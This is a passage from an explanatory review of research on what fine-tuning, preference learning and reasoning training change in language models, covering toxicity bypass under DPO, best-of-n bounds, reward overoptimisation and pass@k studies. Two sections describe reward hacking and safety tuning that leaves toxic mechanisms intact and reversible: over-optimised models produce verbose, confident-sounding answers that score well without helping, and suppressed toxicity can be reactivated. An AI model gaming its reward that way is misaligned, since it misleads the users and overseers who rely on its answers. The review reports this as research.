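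The figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. The original 72 heads account for about 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and the rest required heads outside that circuit. When the researchers searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The extra heads did the same kinds of jobs, so the tuned models seem to use the same method but more of the network to carry it out. The researchers studied only one task, and they say that more tasks and models are needed to find out whether this is typical.

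### Attention to the instruction

Tuning may also make a model's reply depend more strongly on the request. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues as showing that tuning makes a model attend more closely to the words of the instruction. This could help a long answer stay on topic, because a model that attends mainly to its own recent words can drift away from the question.

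But training on instructions can't be essential for this, because Hewitt and colleagues' response-tuned models followed instructions fairly well without any instructions in their tuning data. Either tuning sharpened their attention indirectly, or the base model's attention was already good enough.

A model can infer a task from an instruction or from worked examples, and it may use different attention heads for each. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identifies the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt in Llama models. In both the base and post-trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only seven heads. Post-training seemed to move the heads used for instructions closer to those used for examples, while leaving the example heads unchanged. This fits the idea that tuning connects bare requests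 to abilities that previously needed examples, but the evidence is weak because the number of shared heads did not increase.

### Bypassing toxic directions

Preference learning can suppress a behaviour while leaving the parts that produce it almost untouched. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, showed this with GPT2-medium, an old OpenAI model with about 350 million weights. They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then looked for parts of the MLPs that pushed in the same direction. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

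$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the token's activation vector, the value vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely, and the key vector $k_i$ determines when $v_i$ does so. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to roughly zero. Some value vectors made swear words more likely, and others did the same for insults such as "idiots" and "losers".

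The researchers then used DPO to make harmless continuations more likely relative to toxic ones. They prepared 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3, an increase of about 0.1 bits per token. The training prompts came from the same collection of Wikipedia text, which may have kept this increase small.

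The toxic value vectors and their keys had barely changed. Every set of weights the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But small changes throughout the network had shifted the activations $x$ away from the toxic keys. If such a shift lowers $x\cdot k_i$ from 2 to −2, the multiplier on the toxic vector falls from about 2 to about 0, and the vector has almost no effect. Because the toxic vectors were still there, Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

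Subtracting the probe's direction from the original model's last layer, a much simpler change than DPO, reduced the toxicity score to 0.245. This was about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved, with a similar increase in perplexity.

This supports the view that tuning suppresses old abilities without removing them, but the mechanism isn't quite what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Their wrappers often depended on a few neurons that they could remove, whereas the change in GPT2-medium was spread across the layers. A bypass was also easier to find in this example because the model only had to stop doing something, without learning anything difficult in its place.

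### Which layers change

Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They chose these families because the developers had released versions with supervised fine-tuning but no preference learning, so the comparison would show the effects of supervised fine-tuning alone.

The base and tuned models represented texts in almost the same way until the last layers. In the largest model, their similarity score (1 means identical arrangements of the data) stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. The weights also tended to change most in the later layers.

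Another experiment suggests that tuning does not work mainly by adjusting the output, and that the layers that change most are not necessarily the most useful ones to change. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on different fifths of the network and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the 7-billion-weight model, training one intermediate fifth gave an accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 28% for an adapter spread over all layers. In the 1-billion-weight model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. A small change in the middle of the network can have a large effect by the end because every later layer works on the result.

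The accuracy figures call for some caution because the 32-billion-weight model's best result, 32%, was below the 7-billion-weight model's. This suggests that the training or the test did not bring out what the larger models could do. Zhao and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between base and tuned models, but in the example they describe, accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to show where new knowledge is stored.

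### Similar activations with different features

High similarity between activations can hide important changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model that had already had instruction tuning, on four separate tasks. Three of them used 2,000 examples each, and the fourth used 50. The activations at layer 22 of 26 stayed close to the original ones, but the sparse features computed from them did not:

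| Tuning task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Cosine similarity can make a change look smaller than it is. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 differ by about 28% of that length. A large component that both vectors share can also hide differences in the others. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but it falls to 0 if the first number is removed from each. A sparse autoencoder has thresholds, so a slight change in an activation can switch a feature on or off.

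Chopra reports that tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. After training on natural language inference, four of the ten most disturbed features at layer 22 concerned computer code. This would be evidence against the idea that tuning selects precisely among existing abilities, but ten features is a small sample. The autoencoder was also trained on the original model's activations, so it may describe the tuned model's activations less accurately. If so, part of the apparent change comes from the autoencoder rather than from tuning.

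### Improving a model by switching parts off

Sometimes a model improves without any new training. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads that made a model worse at a task. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, each with about 3 billion weights. For each task, they switched off each head in turn, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of them. They then tested the best combination on new examples.

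Accuracy rose in all twelve pairs of model and task. Most gains were small, but SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic, and Llama-3.2 went from 47.8% to 53.0% on short programming problems.

Switching off a head adds no knowledge of arithmetic, and specifying which three of a model's 700 heads to remove takes about 26 bits. SmolLM3 must therefore already have had most of what it needed for the extra correct answers, and something in the network was interfering. Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they prove for a very simple attention model trained on two tasks. If the tasks need opposite treatment of the same input, training can put the conflicting part in one head. Removing that head then helps one task and harms the other, even though the complete model was the best compromise between them.

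This is good evidence for latent ability, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning changes. The researchers didn't fine-tune any models or compare base models with post-trained ones, so the interference could have come from pretraining or post-training.

### Low intrinsic dimension

Another argument for reuse concerns how many numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust. Among earlier attempts to explain fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, whose title states that intrinsic dimensionality explains its effectiveness. To measure intrinsic dimension, one restricts training to a few random directions:

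$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

The pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the random matrix $P$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only $z$, a list of $d$ numbers. Every weight can change, but only in combinations determined by $P$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that gives nearly the performance of full fine-tuning, commonly 90% of it.

A low value is surprising because nobody chose the directions to suit the task. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost certainly misses a given point but almost always meets a given plane. If a few random directions are enough to find good weights, there must be very many good settings near the pretrained ones. The natural interpretation is that the model learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, and tuning only has to make a small adjustment. The earlier experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen weights also support this.

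But a small adjustment can add a new ability. Suppose a network counts the opening and closing brackets in a text separately but never compares the two totals. Tuning adds one neuron that compares them, and the model can now tell whether a bracket is missing. Probes would find both counts in the base model, and removing the neuron would restore the old behaviour, so by the tests above the change is a wrapper. Yet no prompt would have made the base model do the task.

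A large change in the weights doesn't prove that the model's behavior changed. Reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, can change nearly every weight in it while leaving the model's outputs exactly the same.

Comparing models that differ only in what they learned in pretraining, as in the experiment with plot twists, helps separate reuse of existing abilities from new learning. Such comparisons require control over the pretraining data, which is much cheaper for tiny models than for large ones. Of the studies described here, only the layer comparison covered models above 8 billion weights, and the largest of those had 32 billion. It measured where the models differ but could not establish which abilities they had before tuning.

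## Preference learning as selection among the model's own outputs

Most of the small datasets described so far consist of demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. In preference learning, the model usually writes the answers itself, and people only judge which is better. If a model already writes good answers some of the time, training on these judgements could be enough to make it write them most of the time.

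### What comparisons can do that demonstrations can't

Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrations more probable, which doesn't necessarily make the model's answers good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the supervised loss doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing an unexpected synonym. This loss also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones.

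"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. People preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human comparisons, and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-weight version trained on comparisons was still preferred about 65% of the time after adjusting for length. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

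*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with a text-based web browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between the models' answers. When the system wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest, people preferred it to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%, although a model could do slightly better by avoiding individual demonstrators' occasional mistakes.

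The demonstrations were still necessary. GPT-3 didn't know the browser's commands, so without them it would have produced nothing worth comparing.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. It changes no weights, and it is simple enough that we can calculate how far it moves a model's output.

Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible replies to a prompt that score no higher than a given reply, weighted by their probability. For a single random reply, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ replies falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from the original model is

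$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.84 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the divergence is about 2.65 bits for the whole reply.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has only two possible replies, each with probability 1/2, the divergence can't exceed 1 bit however large $n$ becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely gives the same reply twice. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n=16$ is less than 0.0005 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound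 by a different method.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen reply can beat a fresh one from the original model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. With $n=16$, the fresh reply is one of 17 replies, so it has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best.

| Samples ($n$) | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) | Bits per token, 500-token reply | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.002 | 80% |
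| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 0.005 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 0.009 | 98.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.029 | 99.998% |

A model trained to copy the best of 16 replies from the original model would differ from it by about 0.005 bits per token, yet could win 94% of comparisons with it. The 0.005 bits don't include the information needed to choose the best reply. Picking one reply out of 16 takes 4 bits for every new prompt, which the reward model has to supply, so a small change in the output doesn't mean that good judgement is easy to learn.

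The win rates in the table also hold only if the reward model ranks replies exactly as people would. People preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, well short of the table's 98.5%. Some of that gain may have come from visiting more websites across the 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, suggests comparing answers chosen by the reward model with answers chosen at random, because more samples help only if the reward model scores better answers higher.

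### What InstructGPT's comparisons added

Reinforcement learning builds this kind of selection into the model's weights. Best-of-16 sampling makes the best reply 16 times as likely and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. The optimal solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective also favours high-reward replies, and does so more strongly when the penalty is weaker.

In InstructGPT's training, the penalty kept the model close to the supervised version, which already answered requests. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT, because training larger reward models could be unstable. A reward model could therefore usefully score answers from a model almost 30 times its size.

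In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors rated GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a prefix higher, the supervised model higher still, and the models trained on comparisons highest. They preferred the final InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, which is the best single measure of what training on comparisons added.

We can use the Bradley–Terry model to divide the total improvement between the demonstrations and the comparisons. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the supervised model corresponds to a lead of about 1.0 in reward, and its 85% win rate against GPT-3 to about 1.7. On this scale, the demonstrations contributed about 0.7 and the comparisons about 1.0, somewhat more than half of the total. This division is approximate because the ratings don't fit a single scale well. InstructGPT's 71% win rate against GPT-3 with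 a prefix corresponds to a lead of 0.9, which is smaller than its lead over the supervised model, even though the supervised model was supposed to be the stronger opponent.

The two stages weren't completely separate. The researchers used reward-model scores to choose the final supervised model, so the rankings used to train the reward model had already improved the supervised stage a little. The second stage also added new prompts, so its contribution didn't come only from the rankings.

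### How many comparisons are needed

Human judgements are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance, whatever their size. They improved when given four times as much data, but not when trained on the same data four times.

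Returns diminish beyond such a threshold. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation. Suppose the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ replies then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the average, which grows very slowly. A set of $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ replies, and a divergence of $K$ nats allows roughly a choice among $e^K$. The lower of these two limits determines the greatest possible gain:

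$$\Delta\lesssim\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If every reply were relevant and $K$ were large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only 41%, from about $3.7\sigma$ to $5.3\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the gain on new prompts. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support the exact $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve. The researchers used a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of people, and they selected among sampled replies without training a model to write better ones.

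Preference learning can work with far fewer comparisons when there is less to learn. *DSPA* (2026) describes a method that uses comparisons to choose which of a model's sparse features to adjust. With 250 comparisons, the method did better than DPO trained on the same data, and on a 2-billion-parameter model it remained stable with 100. The features it adjusted most often were general signals of discourse, useful across many prompts. This fits the idea that a few comparisons can select a way of answering that the model already has.

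Data quality matters in preference learning, as it does for demonstrations. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that training on a selected third of a preference dataset, with consistently high-quality answers, gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

### How far a reward model generalises

A reward model might learn only the tastes of the people who trained it. To check this, OpenAI divided InstructGPT's contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6%. The drop is small, particularly since the training contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But all the contractors followed OpenAI's instructions, so the test doesn't show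 how well the reward models would predict the general public's preferences.

Reward models can also transfer to new material. The larger reward model from Stiennon and colleagues, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, matched people's choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between people. It was also sensitive to meaning, scoring the original summary higher in 97.2% of cases than a version in which the researchers had swapped people's roles.

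The reward model was worse at identifying when a shorter summary was better. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the new version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

In the same experiments, loss was again a poor guide to quality. When people chose between two summaries from the model trained on comparisons, the probabilities the supervised model assigned to the summaries predicted their choices no better than chance. The reward models predicted the choices correctly 62% of the time.

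Much of a reward model's ability to compare answers may also come from earlier training. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that first learns from unlabelled data and can then handle new tasks with little or no further tuning. When built on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer.

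### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Because reward models are imperfect, too much optimisation can make outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues found that people's ratings of summaries rose under light optimisation of an early reward model, then fell as optimisation increased. Eventually, the summaries the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

Gao and colleagues measured this decline. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the change in true quality under best-of-$n$ sampling followed

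$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. True quality then peaks at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies. At $d=5$ the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

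Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because optimisation produces replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical result as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Normally distributed random errors in the reward model would not cause such a fall, though random errors with a different distribution could. Suppose the score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in true quality, but stronger selection still improves true quality.

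The KL penalty limits this damage but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early, since true quality at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Using a larger reward model or training it on more comparisons did improve the results.

Selection also reduces variety. Half of the replies that best-of-16 sampling returns come from the top 4.2% of the original model's output. If the model began with a large number of equally likely replies, a change of 2.65 bits would leave the equivalent of about a sixth as many equally likely replies. The RLHF-tuned models that Li and colleagues studied had much more concentrated probabilities than their base models, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference learning from that of the supervised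 fine-tuning that usually comes first.

### Reaching outputs the original model almost never gives

Best-of-16 sampling can make a reply at most 16 times as likely as before. If a model produces its best reply once in a million attempts, a single round of 16 samples will almost never include it.

Repeated rounds of selection can make rare replies much more likely. Suppose that after each round the model learns to reproduce the selected replies exactly, and the next round selects from its new output. Two rounds of best-of-16 are then equivalent to choosing from 256 original replies, and five rounds to choosing from about a million. After five rounds, the one-in-a-million reply would have a probability of 65%. In real training, that reply would probably not appear in the early samples, so the model would have to reach it by generalising from more common ones.

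OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, on tasks such as summarising, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before true quality began to fall. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need about 60,000 replies to diverge as far. The results weren't necessarily as good as the best of 60,000 replies, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement.

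Ten nats is about 14 bits. Specifying one particular 48-token summary, the longest that Stiennon and colleagues aimed for, would take about 750 bits if every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely. The useful part of reinforcement learning therefore depended mostly on what the model could already write. But training can move a model much further. Stiennon and colleagues also published samples from an over-optimised model with a divergence of 250, or about 360 bits if the unit is nats. Its summaries were worse, and it is hard to describe them as selections from what the supervised model would plausibly have written.

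New comparisons might let a model go further without this decline, because people can correct the reward model's mistakes on the latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final quality if the coefficients stayed the same from round to round, which they did not test. InstructGPT made little use of this approach, since most of its comparisons were between outputs of supervised models.

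Preference data can also improve a model when both answers in a pair are weak. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports strong gains from such pairs, and finds that a model can surpass the quality of the data it learns from. Copying the preferred answers could not produce this result, so the model must have generalised from the difference between the two answers. That is more than selection among the answers in the data, although the model may already have been able to produce the better answers it gives after training.

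## Reasoning training with few examples or plain rewards

Most of the training described so far is meant to produce answers that people like, and a base model may only need the right style to do that. Difficult mathematics is a harder test of elicitation, because one wrong step can make a well-written answer useless. A reasoning model writes out a long solution before it answers, and it may check a result, correct a mistake or try another method as it goes. In 2025, several groups tried to produce this behaviour with about a thousand examples, or with rewards based only on whether the final answer was right.

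### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions written by a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used a method they call budget forcing, in which software replaces the model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait", so the model continues reasoning and sometimes finds its own mistake.

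| Model | Solutions used in reasoning training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions. AIME has only 30 problems; s1 went from 8 correct answers to 15, and budget forcing added two more.

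The grading model marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, so the training can't have worked mainly by supplying right answers. The choice of questions mattered, since choosing them at random, by length alone or by diversity alone lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that a model fine-tuned on 817 solutions scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on the MATH dataset. An earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. They propose that the number of examples needed depends on how much relevant knowledge the model already has and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the task is. But they had also picked their problems from tens of millions of candidates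 and paired them with unusually detailed solutions. The comparison therefore shows that a small set of careful examples can beat a large ordinary dataset, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer examples.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further than the s1 experiment allows when it concludes that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". Muennighoff and colleagues started from a model that had already been through post-training, which may have included plenty of mathematics. The solutions they trained it on came from a stronger model, so they could have taught it new methods as well as elicited ones it already had. The original model still did worse than s1 when Muennighoff and colleagues gave it 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer.

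### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the simplest form, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $b$ is the average reward on that problem. Solutions that beat the average become more probable and the others less so. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is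 one reason to expect the method to depend on what the model can already do.

Training on one carefully chosen example can markedly improve a model's reasoning, according to a 2025 experiment by Wang and others cited in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026). The answer to an AIME math problem, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most about 10 bits. The model may attempt the problem thousands of times, but that one number determines every reward, so the rewards add no further information from outside. The wording of the problem and the choice of that problem over others also provide information, but everything else the model learns from comes from its own solutions.

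Gains from rewards that carry no information are harder to explain. Shao and others trained models with random rewards, as Karan and Du (2025) mention in *Reasoning with Sampling*, and reported gains. If the reward doesn't depend on the solution, the average of $r-b$ is zero for every solution and the expected gradient is zero too, so training should only make the model drift at random.

Practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO depart from this formula by limiting how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 10% can rise only to 12%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The limit therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones. Over many updates, this could make the model more confident in whatever it already preferred, even when the rewards are noise.

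### Better answers from unchanged weights

Karan and Du's experiments show that more confidence alone can greatly improve a model's score. They changed only how their models choose text, without training them. One familiar way to make a model more confident is to lower the temperature $\tau$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales, so that likely tokens become even more likely.

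Karan and Du's own method, power sampling, does this to whole solutions. It aims to pick each solution with a probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, with $\alpha=4$. Unlike lowering the temperature, this favours openings that lead to solutions the model is confident about. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same solution. Opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to one of three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. With $\alpha=2$, power sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and B a weight of $3\times0.2^2=0.12$, so it chooses A 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 1/2 instead squares the probabilities of the openings themselves, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so the model chooses A 31% of the time.

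Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of text, then repeatedly goes back to a random point and rewrites from there. After each rewrite, the algorithm randomly keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that favour the one more probable under the model, and no program checks the answer.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
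|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 74.0% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B two-thirds of the gain from GRPO, and power sampling gave 87%. This is strong evidence that much of GRPO's gain came from abilities the model already had. However, power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends power sampling by using the model's uncertainty to guide it.

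Karan and Du's most dramatic result is weaker evidence. Power sampling beat GRPO by 59.8 points on HumanEval with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4% and had hardly improved its mathematics. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

Even a single word can produce part of the gain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) kept all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations. When they added it at the last layer, it closed more than half the gap between the untrained and fully trained models on six mathematics tests. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". When they instead put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers, accuracy rose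 by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect. The opening "Alright" had a similar effect in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. A score that one word can raise this much was a poor measure of the model's ability, and random rewards may have helped partly by correcting faults like this.

Test contamination could also explain the gains. MATH500 is drawn from the MATH problems, which have been public since 2021, so Qwen2.5 may have seen the questions and answers in pretraining. If so, the later training could be bringing out memorized answers instead of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues checked their 1,000 examples for overlap with the test questions, but this doesn't rule out overlap in the pretraining data. Gains on problems written after pretraining are more convincing.

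### What many attempts can and can't show

If reinforcement learning only draws out solutions that a base model already produces now and then, the base model should catch up when it gets more attempts. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Unlike best-of-$n$ sampling, it doesn't require anyone to pick out the correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

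$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Suppose training moves a problem from the second row to the first. With one attempt, the model seems to have gained a new ability. But with 1,024 attempts, the untrained model usually solves the problem too, so training has made correct solutions 500 times as likely, a change of about 9 bits. If the problem starts in the third row instead, the untrained model will almost certainly fail all 1,024 times, even though it can produce the solution. A run of 1,024 failures is compatible with a success rate as high as about 0.3%. Because a language model gives every possible text some probability, it would solve any problem with enough attempts. Pass@$k$ can therefore show that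 a model can solve a problem within $k$ attempts, but not that it can't solve it at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original also solved.

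The pattern is clear in their training run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's accuracy on new problems but barely changed which ones it could ever solve. After that, the model improved mostly on the problems it was training on, and the number of new problems it could ever solve fell.

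Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained one has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and almost none on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63% of them on average and the untrained model solves 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model solves about 70% and the untrained model about 99%.

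The results from Yue and colleagues are more mixed than their claim that untrained models consistently do better. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms after 150 steps. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the untrained one, and on new Omni-MATH problems three of them did. The largest difference in either direction is about two percentage points, which suggests that moderate training leaves the range of problems a model can solve roughly unchanged.

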